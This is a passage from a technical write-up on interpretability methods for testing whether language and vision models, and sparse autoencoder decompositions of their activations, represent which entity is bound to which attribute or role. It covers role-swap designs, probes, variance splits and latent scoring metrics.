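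Using all four texts also isolates binding in the model's answers. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* found that attributes in later positions got higher probabilities whichever entity they belonged to. Suppose we ask where Alice lives and measure the logit difference for France over Thailand, where binding contributes ±3 and a preference for the country mentioned last contributes ±1. The difference is 2 for "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", −4 with the names exchanged, −2 with the countries exchanged, and 4 with both exchanged. Exchanging only the countries gives a binding estimate of $(2 - (-2))/2 = 2$, which is too small. Averaging all four differences, with the sign reversed when Alice lives in Thailand, gives $(2 + 4 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3$.

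All four texts share a confound, because each person appears in a sentence with their own country and no other. A latent that registers which words occur close together would pass the test. Feng and Steinhardt addressed this by adding a second template, which lists all the names before all the countries: "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." A result that holds in both templates can't come from nearness alone.

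### Subjects and objects

Exchanging the nouns in "The lawyer saved the author" also changes which noun comes first. Here the passive voice supplies the missing texts:

1. The lawyer saved the author.
2. The author saved the lawyer.
3. The author was saved by the lawyer.
4. The lawyer was saved by the author.

The lawyer is the rescuer in sentences 1 and 3 and comes first in sentences 1 and 4. Adding the activations for 1 and 3 and subtracting those for 2 and 4 isolates the rescuer. The words "was" and "by" each occur once in the added pair and once in the subtracted pair, so any fixed contribution from them cancels. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) crossed voice with role exchange in this way to compare sentence representations.

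With passive sentences, a researcher also has to specify which role a latent stands for. In active sentences the subject is always the one who acts, so a latent labelled "lawyer as subject" could equally well be "lawyer as rescuer". In sentence 4, which is passive, the lawyer is the subject but is the one who gets saved, so only "lawyer as subject" applies.

### Where in the text a swap can show

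In most language models, the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Texts 1 and 3 both begin with "Alice lives in", so their vectors at those three words are identical, and comparing them there cannot test the model or the decomposition. Likewise, "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The doctor was helped by the lawyer" have identical vectors at "doctor", so no latent at that token can mark the doctor as helper in one and helped in the other.

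At the first full stop, text 1 contains Alice and France while text 2 contains Bob and France, so the exchange is still a replacement and a marginal "Alice" latent will rightly change. The texts have the same content only once the last name or country has appeared. They are therefore best compared at the final full stop or a later token, where all four texts also have the same current word. Models that read in both directions, such as the older text encoder BERT, don't have this limit. Denning and colleagues could also read BERT's activation at the verb, but they note that in left-to-right models only the final token can reflect the whole sentence.

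The limit also affects the two members of a pair differently. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in "Tim loves tea" the model can't copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". Only the vector at "tea" can hold information about its partner. "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?" may therefore depend on different binding information, so a researcher should ask both.

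### Choices in the template

Two pairs make the smallest complete design, but each pair's position in the list then coincides with any tag the model gives it. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates one binding-ID vector by averaging activations at the query over prompts that ask about the first pair, and another over prompts that ask about the second. It then subtracts one vector, adds the other, and counts a "flip" when the model gives the other entity's attribute. A model that looked up pairs only by position would also flip.

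Longer lists help, partly because they include pairs that are not at either end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and built inputs that distinguish retrieval by position from other retrieval methods. Position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A list of two pairs has no middle, so a two-pair test is likely to overstate the role of position.

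With three pairs, a researcher can exchange the countries of two people, and the answer about the third should not change. Three pairs also allow a rotation, in which each item takes the next item's tag. Feng and Steinhardt rotated the tags of the entities and, separately, those of the attributes. Tag matching predicts that the answers rotate in opposite directions in the two cases. With two pairs, rotating in either direction gives the same exchange, so the test would miss this difference. However, three pairs give $6 \times 6 = 36$ texts (six bindings in six sentence orders each), and every added pair makes a single swap a smaller part of the whole activation.

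Names and attributes should each be one token long. If one name takes two tokens and another takes one, exchanging them shifts later words, so activations can no longer be compared position by position. Long attributes can also make interventions fail. When Feng and Steinhardt used sentence-long biographies as attributes, replacing the entity activations worked as expected, but replacing the attribute activations did not, because the intervention covered only the first token of each biography.

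Models also store binding information on the tokens after each name and attribute. Feng and Steinhardt found it on both the entity's token and the next one, and treated the two as a unit. In a multiple-choice task, they replaced the activations at the last token of each option word and the whitespace after it. This almost completely reversed which label the model attached to which option, even though those tokens were the same in both texts. The template should therefore put the same words and punctuation after every name and attribute, and the researcher should include those tokens when looking for binding.

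A useful variation is to put filler between the pairs, because a result from four short sentences may not carry over to a long document. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact". Their account of retrieval held up over a tenfold increase in length. With much more filler, positional information became less precise and the model relied less on looking up the queried word's partner.

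The question should come after the facts and stay the same across all four texts. If it came first, the model could pick out the relevant country while reading and never represent the other pair. Feng and Steinhardt put answer options before the question in their multiple-choice task for this reason. In their main task, the text names a country and the question asks for a city, so the model can't simply copy the answer and has to find France through Alice, then recall Paris.

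A model that ignores word order can still guess from plausibility who did the biting in "dog bites man". Denning and colleagues used reversible sentences, in which either person is equally likely to do the action. Guessing is also a problem with facts about where people live, since a model may infer from the name that Pierre lives in France. The simplest fix is to pair every name with every country equally often.

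Finally, anything fitted to the inputs, such as a probe, a TPR or an average tag vector, needs testing on fillers or pairings of fillers left out of the fit. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* estimated the ID vectors on half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the test names were new. What to hold out depends on the hypothesis. Tags need new names, while a TPR needs new pairings of familiar names and countries. All four texts built from the same names and countries must stay on the same side of the split, or the test content will also appear in the fitting data in another order.

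### Swaps in vision benchmarks

Benchmarks for models that match images with captions have used swaps for years, and they show how these details go wrong. The model usually gets an image, the correct caption and a slightly different wrong caption, called a hard negative. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order). One part tests which object has which property, another tests relations between objects, and two test sensitivity to word order. The paper found that models often behaved as if captions were unordered lists of words.

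ARO and similar benchmarks produce their negatives by rule, swapping or shuffling words, which often gives absurd captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", an example from *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The same paper tested two models that never see the image, one that scores how plausible a sentence is and one that scores its grammar. Each model picked the caption it scored higher, and together they beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten benchmark tasks. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect only a preference for sensible sentences.

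To build SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible negatives. They checked by hand that each one was wrong for its image, because a plausible change can leave a caption true, as when "child" becomes "girl" and the child is a girl. They then scored both captions of every item with the two blind models and placed the items on a grid by each model's score gap between the captions. For each cell, they found the opposite cell, where both gaps have reversed signs, and discarded items at random from the fuller one until the two held the same number. The blind models now score the wrong caption higher as often as the right one.

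SugarCrepe also labels its negatives by type. SWAP negatives exchange two concepts already in the caption, REPLACE negatives substitute a new one and ADD negatives add one. Only 912 of the 7,512 items are swaps, of which 246 exchange objects and 666 exchange attributes. Replacements and additions make up the other 88% of the items behind an overall SugarCrepe score, so the swap scores alone are a better guide to binding. Each swap item still has only one image, so it tests only one member of the swap pair.

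*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has an image for the swapped caption as well as the original. Each of its 400 examples pairs two captions that use the same words in different orders, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four expert annotators wrote the captions and found the photographs by hand.

Not every Winoground item swaps roles. "It's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire" share their words, but the rearrangement changes which object is described. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) counts 56 of the 400 images and 50 of the captions as unusual or hard to parse. Models still did poorly on 171 items without such complications, but they also had trouble matching the image to either caption, and rewording the captions to share fewer words did not fix this. Failing a Winoground item is therefore weak evidence that a model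 lacks binding in particular.

Generated inputs avoid much of this. Lo compared text encoders on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours, each of which defines a scene and its swap. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, generated simple images of coloured shapes to test whether an encoder represents which shape is on which side. Each trial has these steps:

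1. Pick two different shapes and two colours and draw the query, for example a red circle on the left and a green square on the right.
2. Draw the correct match with the same shapes in the same places, but in two colours that the query doesn't use, such as blue and yellow.
3. Draw two distractors with the shapes exchanged, in different colours, and a third that has the left-hand shape on both sides.
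4. Choose the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

The query and the correct match share no colours, so the encoder can't succeed by matching colours. The same precaution works for text, where a binding difference measured with Alice and France should reappear with new names and countries.

Chance is 25%, and only five of the 26 encoders exceeded it. The best, Barlow Twins, reached 44.6%, while the CLIP models scored 12.6% to 13.8%, so they systematically chose the wrong images. Chance is arguably too low a baseline, because the third distractor replaces one of the query's shapes. An encoder that detects the missing shape but ignores the arrangement would choose at random among the other three images and score 33%. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg are clearly above that.

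The control task also mixes exchanges with replacements. The encoder has to tell whether two images have the same arrangement of shapes, regardless of colour. About half of the "different" pairs exchange the shapes, and the rest introduce a new shape. An encoder that detected every new shape but no exchanges would score about 75%, and the best encoder scored 75.0%. That may be a coincidence, but scoring exchanges and replacements separately would settle it.

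### Checking that the model solves the task

Before looking inside a model, the researcher should check that it answers correctly on both members of each pair. If it can't tell who lives in France, the activations may contain no binding, in which case a decomposition that shows none is accurate. Scoring the members separately hides this failure. Thrush and colleagues give a model credit for an example's text score only if it picks the right caption for both images, and for the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. The group score requires all four choices to be right. A model that assigned random scores would earn the text and image scores a quarter of the time each, and the group score a sixth of the time, because both correct pairings must outscore both wrong ones.

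The equivalent for the four texts is to ask about both people in every text and keep the set only if all eight answers are correct. If binding contributes only 0.5 to the logit difference instead of 3, the model that prefers the country mentioned last always names that country. It is right about Alice in texts 2 and 4 and wrong in texts 1 and 3, so its accuracy on Alice is 50%, but it never gets all eight answers in a set right.

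Such a model still has some binding information. To recover it, Feng and Steinhardt used a calibrated accuracy. They computed the median log probability over all texts and questions separately for the first and second attributes, subtracted each median from the corresponding log probabilities, and then compared the answers. This removes the preference for late positions without using the correct answers. Calibration is reasonable for testing whether a decomposition keeps the binding information in an activation, but a claim about how the model behaves needs the uncalibrated answers.

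Screening also limits the conclusion to inputs the model handles, so the researcher should report how many sets passed. If most fail, it is better to switch to an easier template or a more capable model than to rely on the few sets that passed.

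## Confirming that the activations carry binding

If the latents stay the same under a role swap, the decomposition may have dropped the binding information, or the activation may never have contained it. A researcher therefore has to measure binding in the activations before concluding that the decomposition failed.

A model that answers every question about a set of swapped texts correctly must hold the binding somewhere, but not necessarily at any particular site, since a transformer can store each pair at its own token. Huang and colleagues prove that when each layer depends only on the layer before it, binding information can never increase from one layer to the next. Latents depend only on the activation, so by the same argument they can't carry more binding information than it does. If the vector at the final full stop is identical for both pairings, no SAE trained there can separate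 them. The theorem concerns whole layers, however, and a single token's vector can gain binding information at a later layer, when attention brings it in from other tokens. A check that the activations carry binding therefore has to use the exact layer and token position that the decomposition covers.

### Distance between swapped inputs

The simplest measure is the distance between the activations of two role-swapped inputs. If the distance is zero, the activations don't carry the binding that distinguishes the two inputs. A distance of 0.24 is hard to interpret without a reference, because some networks spread all their vectors further apart than others.

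Lo takes the reference from a third caption that names the same things without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Let $t$ and $t'$ be the vectors of the two swapped captions and $a$ the vector of this neutral one, all scaled to length one. Then

$$d = \lVert t - t' \rVert, \qquad \delta = 1 - \min(t \cdot a,\; t' \cdot a), \qquad \text{usage} = \frac{d}{2\sqrt{2\delta}}$$

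The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their dot product, so each caption lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral one. The two captions are therefore at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart, and usage is their actual distance divided by that maximum. The neutral caption must not depend on the pairing, because using the midpoint of $t$ and $t'$ would make usage close to 1 for any two nearby captions, however little they differed.

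Lo measured usage on 675 quartets, each combining two of ten objects with two of six colours. Across 18 text encoders, average usage ran from 0.248 for ALIGN to 0.349 for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further with swapped captions among the wrong answers. For one of the original CLIP models, the average distance between a caption and its swap was 0.237 out of a possible 0.936, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97. These encoders respond to the swap, so they are not pairing-blind, but the distance averages only a quarter to a third of its possible maximum.

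Part of that response may come from the order of the colours, which the swap also reverses, rather than from binding. Also measuring the reordered captions, such as "a blue dog and a red car", could cancel the order effects, as with the four texts about Alice and Bob.

Distance also doesn't establish whether anything can use the difference. In a model that matches images to captions, the margin between the right caption and its swap can't exceed $d$, so a small distance limits performance. Lo checked this on 66,598 decisions by 14 models on SugarCrepe's swap and replacement items. Accuracy rose from 58% in the tenth of items with the smallest distances to 93% in the tenth with the largest. But accuracy can improve with little or no increase in distance. Two fine-tuned models reached at least 85% overall, against 77.5% for the original CLIP, with distances about equal to CLIP's or slightly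 larger. Raw distances are also a poor way to compare models. Across the 14 models, accuracy on swaps had a correlation of −0.15 with average distance on the benchmark and 0.59 with usage.

A small distance between the activations for a sentence and its role-swapped version does not show that binding is missing, because a later layer can amplify the difference if it always points in a predictable direction. Probes test for that predictability.

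### Binding information beyond the features

Huang and colleagues measure binding in bits. Let $O$ be the object code of a scene, $F$ its feature code and $Z$ the network's representation. The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about which objects a scene contains before one looks at $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

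This quantity measures content as well as binding. Suppose every scene has two objects that differ in both colour and shape, drawn from four colours and four shapes. There are six pairs of colours, six pairs of shapes and two ways to match them, which gives 72 equally likely scenes and an entropy of about 6.17 bits. A vector that records the colours and shapes perfectly, but not how they match, removes $\log_2 36 \approx 5.17$ bits of that entropy, so it would score 84% without any binding.

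The remedy is to count only what the representation adds once the features are known. Because the objects determine the features, adding $F$ to $O$ changes nothing, and the chain rule for information gives

$$I(O;Z) = I(O,F;Z) = I(F;Z) + I(O;Z \mid F)$$

Rearranging gives the conditional binding information:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z) - H(F) + H(F \mid Z)$$

In the example, the vector without pairings scores $5.17 - 5.17 = 0$.

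$H(O)$ and $H(F)$ depend only on how the researcher generated the scenes, but estimating $H(O \mid Z)$ and $H(F \mid Z)$ requires probes. A probe that outputs probabilities has a cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the right answer. This loss equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's errors. A weak object probe therefore overstates $H(O \mid Z)$, which makes the binding look smaller than it is. A weak feature probe overstates $H(F \mid Z)$, which makes the binding look larger because that term enters with a plus sign. The conditional estimate is thus neither a lower nor an upper bound unless one of the probes is close to perfect.

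Role-swap inputs allow a safer version. For the texts about Alice and Bob, the researcher can give the probe the names and countries along with the activation, so the probe has to predict only the pairing, which is one bit. If its average loss on new texts is 0.3 bits, the activation carries at least about 0.7 bits of information about the binding, and a better probe could only raise that estimate.

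#### Summary tokens and spatial tokens

Huang and colleagues applied their measure to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a spatial token, for each one. It also has a summary token, a vector that many applications use to represent the whole image.

Each image contained 18 different objects that together covered six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. The researchers trained on 39,200 images and tested on 9,800 with feature combinations that did not occur in training. They used one probe per possible object and gave each probe the correct labels for the objects before it in a fixed order, because the presence of one object affects the odds of another. Without those labels, the total loss of one type of probe rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

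They compared a linear probe, a quadratic probe (which also uses products of pairs of activation values), and a deep probe (a four-layer network) on the summary token. For the spatial tokens, they used a probe that takes a weighted average of the tokens, with separate weights for each object, and then applies a quadratic readout. On the test set, $H(O)$ was 39.9 bits and $H(F)$ was 7.0, so binding could add at most 32.9 bits beyond the features.

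| Site and probe | $I(O;Z)$ | $I(O;Z \mid F)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All spatial tokens, weighted average | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The summary token thus holds less than half of the binding information, as far as these probes can detect. A linear probe recovers almost none of it, and a deep network recovers little more than a quadratic probe, which suggests that most of the information present is encoded in products of activation dimensions. Huang and colleagues then built each object's quadratic weights from a colour part and a shape part, so that the "red square" and "red circle" probes shared the same "red" weights. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits, which favours a systematic code over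 a separate arbitrary code for each object.

The 0.3 bits also depend strongly on the choice of feature probe. The calculation subtracts the feature information that a quadratic probe found. Using the linear feature probe's loss instead gives $39.9 - 34.2 - 7.0 + 4.4 = 3.1$ bits, about ten times as much, with the same representation and object probe.

The raw image also contains all of the binding information, so the 94% for the spatial tokens shows that the network has kept this information where a fairly simple probe can reach it, but not that the network has computed the pairings. For most objects in an image, the probe's largest weight fell on the patch that showed the object, as one would expect if each patch stores its own colour and shape. A researcher who probes all the tokens of a text should also probe the input embeddings, since words and their positions also determine who lives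 where.

Results for pooled vectors depend on how complex the scene is. Uselis and colleagues found that probes could recover the pairing from CLIP's vectors almost perfectly for two-object scenes. Huang and colleagues used 18 objects per image. When they increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, the share of binding information in CLIP's pooled vector fell. The findings are therefore compatible, and a site that passes with two pairs may fail with ten.

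High probe accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Uselis and colleagues rebuilt scene vectors by adding up object vectors, then probed the sums. For CLIP, accuracy was 0.99 on text and 0.98 on one set of images. A baseline labelled "random", presumably an encoder with untrained weights, scored 0.82 on the text and 0.90 on the images.

### Splitting the variance

Probes need training data and can fail even when the activations carry binding. Analysis of variance, which needs no training, splits the activations from a balanced set of inputs into a part for each factor and a part for each combination of factors. The four texts about Alice and Bob are the smallest case, with effects $u$ for name order, $v$ for country order and $w$ for binding. The signs that multiply these effects each average to zero over the four texts and are uncorrelated, so the total variance is $\lVert u\rVert^2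 + \lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2$. Binding's share is $\lVert w\rVert^2$ divided by this total.

The same arithmetic works on a single number. Dawlah and colleagues measured the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" as the one who acts in four sentences:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
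| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The average log-odds is 3.44, a general lean towards "doctor". Role (agent or patient) moves the log-odds by 5.13 either side of that average, position (first or second) by 0.44, and voice (active or passive) by 0.25. Role accounts for 99% of the variance in this example. If the average were not separated from these effects, the lean towards "doctor" would make the model look much better at recognising the doctor as agent than as patient.

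Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied the method to larger grids. Their prompts state that an event runs between dates in two months, $A$ and $B$, and that this takes the same time as the period between a date in month $C$ and one in a month the model must supply. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are January, March and May, the answer is July. Exchanging January and March changes the interval from two months to ten and the answer to March. With 12 months in each place there are 1,728 prompts for each wording, and the activation at the last token splits exactly into

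$$h(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $h_A$ is the average over all prompts with a given first month, minus $\mu$. The pairwise term $h_{AB}$ is the average over all prompts with a given first and second month, minus $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$. The three-way term is the remainder. All the terms are orthogonal on average, so their shares of the variance sum to one.

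In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of the $A$–$B$ interaction peaked at layer 15 and then fell. Around layers 17 and 18, the share of the three-way interaction rose sharply, and this term began to depend mainly on the correct answer. Arora and colleagues also tested which terms the model needs by subtracting them. Subtracting the $A$–$B$ interaction reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17, while subtracting the three-way interaction reduced it from about layer 18 onwards. Subtracting the $A$–$B$ interaction at layer 15 also prevented the usual rise of the three-way interaction. They found the same order of events in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

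The other two pairwise interactions also varied regularly with the difference between their months, yet removing them hardly changed the answers. In control prompts that merely listed three talks on different dates, the pairwise interactions were small but showed the same regularity. Such regularity can thus arise because related words occur together, so a researcher should check an interaction's size and its effect on the answer before treating it as the model's binding code.

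Interaction terms do not always correspond to binding, because what counts as an interaction depends on the choice of factors. Suppose the subject and object of a sentence vary independently over a list of occupations, and the network uses a tensor product code. The activation is then one vector for the subject plus one for the object, so the interaction is zero. But "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" have different vectors, so the network has bound each word to its role. The binding is in the additive terms because each factor is the word in a particular role. To measure binding as an interaction, the researcher must use filler and role as the two factors, or position and voice, as in the four doctor sentences. The months study varied the contents of three slots, so its interactions measure what the model computes from several months together rather than which month is in which slot.

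The number of prompts also grows quickly, and a fourth month would raise it from 1,728 to 20,736. Role-swap tests can avoid this by restricting each factor to two values, but then we learn about only a few words at a time.

### Sentence similarity and attention heads

Another approach is to ask whether sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors. Denning and colleagues wrote 94 base sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with four variants:

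| Variant | Example | Roles | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active |
| Passive paraphrase | The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive |
| Role swap | The author saved the lawyer | Exchanged | Active |
| All changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer | Exchanged | Passive |

They used BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. For each sentence they took the final layer's activation at the full stop, or at the summary token in BERT, and computed cosine similarities. In all four models, the role swap was closer to the base sentence than the passive paraphrase was, with z-scores from 6.9 to 8.3. The role swap was also closer than the version with near-synonyms, which has the same roles and structure as the base sentence. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they ranked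 the passive paraphrase above the role swap (z = 9.27).

Despite these results, the vectors could still contain a useful role signal that accounts for a small part of the cosine similarity. The role swap and the passive paraphrase both move the lawyer from first to second place, but the role swap also changes the rescuer, while the paraphrase also changes the voice, which adds "was" and "by". The comparison therefore shows that voice affects the whole vector more than role does.

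In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such a signal using 1,200 sentences they wrote about giving, such as "The milk was given to the woman by the man", in 12 grammatical structures. They trained linear classifiers on ten of the structures to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver or had them swapped, and tested on the other two. With whole activation vectors, accuracy was mostly below 60% (chance is 50%). At the best layer, which was in GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out, so the classifiers there had not learned a general rule.

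Attention heads gave much better results. Each layer has several heads, and a head's weights determine how much each word draws on every other word. Ten weights per sentence from one head near the end of BERT were enough for 79% accuracy, with similar results across structures. For comparison, 70.3% of the human participants gave higher similarity ratings to pairs with the same roles. In most structures, the verb and the thing given both put more weight on the giver than on the receiver. Denning and colleagues could run this test only in BERT, because it needs weights from earlier words to later ones.

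The classifier may partly explain the weak results for whole vectors. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss role information encoded nonlinearly, and on DINOv2's summary token the linear probe missed nearly all of the binding that a quadratic probe found. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models (2026)* reached a more positive conclusion by probing much smaller models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters and frozen weights. It reports that role information emerges from ordinary pretraining and that some neurons respond selectively to particular roles. However, disabling the neurons associated with agents hurt the smaller models and improved the larger ones, so a neuron that tracks a role doesn't necessarily help the model.

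### Choosing the site

These results show that a network can represent binding even when it is weak or missing in the vector a researcher reads. DINOv2 keeps binding in its spatial tokens but loses more than half of it in the summary token. Some of BERT's attention heads have weights that track the giver across many sentence structures, but linear classifiers recover little information about binding from its sentence vectors. One would expect this from a network that stores each role-filler pair at its own token, or uses attention to match roles with fillers, and doesn't need to put every pair into one vector. However, McCoy and colleagues found evidence that GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, encodes multiple role-filler pairs at each token position.

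A sensible first step is to compute the four-text interaction at every layer and at each token from the point where the texts have the same content. This takes little compute and shows where to train probes. The researcher then trains linear and quadratic probes at the most promising sites and tests them on names and countries that were not in the training data. If no single position carries much binding, a probe that reads several tokens together can show whether the information is spread across them. In that case, the researcher also has to compare the latents token by token.

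The probe's result on the activation is the baseline for judging the decomposition. Suppose a probe trained on the activation recovers 0.8 of the one bit that distinguishes the two pairings. If the same kind of probe trained on the latents recovers 0.1, the decomposition has lost most of the binding or made it much harder to read. If the probe on the activation instead recovers only 0.1, the latents have almost no binding to capture at that site, and the researcher should move to another one.

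## Checking whether the latents change in the right way

Once researchers have used a probe to find binding in the activations at a site, they can check whether the decomposition preserves it. With an SAE, they encode the activations from all four texts about Alice and Bob, record every latent's value, and compare how the values change between texts with the changes that each binding code predicts.

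### Lining up the tokens and sorting the latents

The four texts have to match token by token. To ensure this, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how the small language model GPT-2 predicts who receives an object, used only one-token names, places and objects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built 32,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement and kept examples of equal length with corresponding words at the same positions. As a control, it also changed a distractor noun, which, unlike changing the subject, doesn't require a different verb. A latent that changes equally in both cases isn't tracking the subject. The paper chose latents on some templates and words and tested them on others, which guards against latents that match a pairing only by chance.

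At the final full stop, where all four texts have the same content, we can classify most latents by their values on the four texts. A latent that depends only on content, such as "Alice is mentioned", has the same value on all four and changes only if another name replaces Alice. A latent that doesn't respond to exchanges or replacements, such as a full-stop detector, is irrelevant to the test. As before, a latent for the slot "Alice comes first" has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, and one for the pairing "Alice lives in France" has 1, 0, 0, 1. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found latents similar to the slot kind, which indicate whether a name comes before or after the word "and".

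At earlier tokens, where a model may keep tags, the researcher has to compare each latent both at the same position and at the same word. Swapping the countries moves a "France" latent with its word from the first country's position to the second, while a "first country" latent stays in place. An "Alice's country" latent also stays, because Alice is still first. Swapping the names distinguishes these last two latents, because only the "Alice's country" latent then moves to the second position.

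An SAE can make a latent appear to follow a pairing by combining name and country signals that the network hasn't combined. Suppose the activation encodes only which name and which country come first, so that $h = m + n\,u + c\,v$ with no interaction. A latent that adds the two signals and has a high threshold can be active on text 1 alone. Its four-text sum is then $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, although the activation's sum is zero.

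The full pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 can't arise this way if the latent has a fixed threshold. Before the SAE applies its nonlinear function, each latent's value $p$ is a linear function of the activation, so an activation without interaction gives

$$p_1 + p_4 = p_2 + p_3$$

If $p_1$ and $p_4$ are both above the threshold, $p_2$ and $p_3$ can't both be below it. A latent that is active on texts 1 and 4 and inactive on texts 2 and 3 is therefore good evidence that the activation has an interaction and that the latent responds to it.

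Pre-activations, the values before the nonlinear function, are also useful when a latent shows no change. Their four-text sum is the latent's encoder row multiplied by the activation's interaction $4w$. A latent can have a large sum and still be inactive on every text because it never reaches its threshold.

Latents also switch on and off for reasons unrelated to binding. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents at a noun with and without adjectives before it, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay active. They measured the share that didn't:

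$$\text{lost share} = \frac{\text{latents active without the adjective but not with it}}{\text{latents active without the adjective}}$$

They found a substantial mismatch between how much people think such a change alters the concept and how much it alters the set of active latents. A role-swap test therefore needs a baseline for how much the active latents change when the facts stay the same. Texts 1 and 4 provide one, because they state the same facts in a different order.

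Top-k SAEs make the problem worse because they keep only the $k$ latents with the highest pre-activations, so when a swap switches one latent on, another has to switch off. Bolik and colleagues point out that such an SAE can't add latents for "yellow" without dropping others. If a latent switches off while its pre-activation hardly changes, other latents have probably displaced it, so the switch-off shouldn't count as a response to the swap.

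The researcher can then compare the sorted latents with the predictions for each code. Latents with the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 fit a list of pairings or a TPR. If every latent follows content or a slot, the researcher should look at earlier tokens, where tags or co-location would produce new combinations of the same latents. The decomposition fails if the activation's interaction is clearly above zero and affects the model's answer, but no latent, group of latents or combination of latents at a token reflects it.

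### Scores and what a role-blind latent gets

Sorting by hand works for a few latents, but an SAE with thousands of latents needs scores. The baseline for each score is what a marginal latent would get.

The most common score is best F1, which treats a latent as a detector for one pairing. Precision $P$ is the share of inputs with the latent active that contain the pairing, recall $R$ is the share of inputs with the pairing that activate the latent, and

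$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For each pairing, the researcher takes the highest F1 that any latent achieves, then averages over the pairings. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) calls this average coverage and applies it to SAEs trained on models that play board games, where the board state provides the correct labels. Because the score depends on the threshold for counting a latent as active, ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 were tried and the best was kept.

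Flip share measures how many latents switch on or off. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the sets of latents active on the original and swapped inputs:

$$\text{flip share} = \frac{\text{latents in exactly one of } A \text{ and } A'}{\text{latents in at least one of them}}$$

Value change is the graded version, where $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are latent $i$'s values on the two inputs:

$$\text{value change} = \frac{\sum_i |f_i - f'_i|}{\sum_i (f_i + f'_i)}$$

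The flip share and the value change both run from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two inputs share no active latents. An SAE with only marginal latents gets 0 on both. If magnitude carries the order and two latents go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the flip share is still 0, but the value change is $1.2/2 = 0.6$.

The table applies these ideas to single latents on the four texts. The pairing sum is the four-text sum.

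| Latent | Values on texts 1–4 | Pairing sum | Flips between texts 1 and 2 | F1 for "Alice lives in France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is mentioned | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No | 0.67 |
| Alice comes first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Alice lives in France | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Alice lives in France and comes first | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Alice lives in France, graded | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.2 | No | 0.67, or 1.00 with a threshold of 0.5 |

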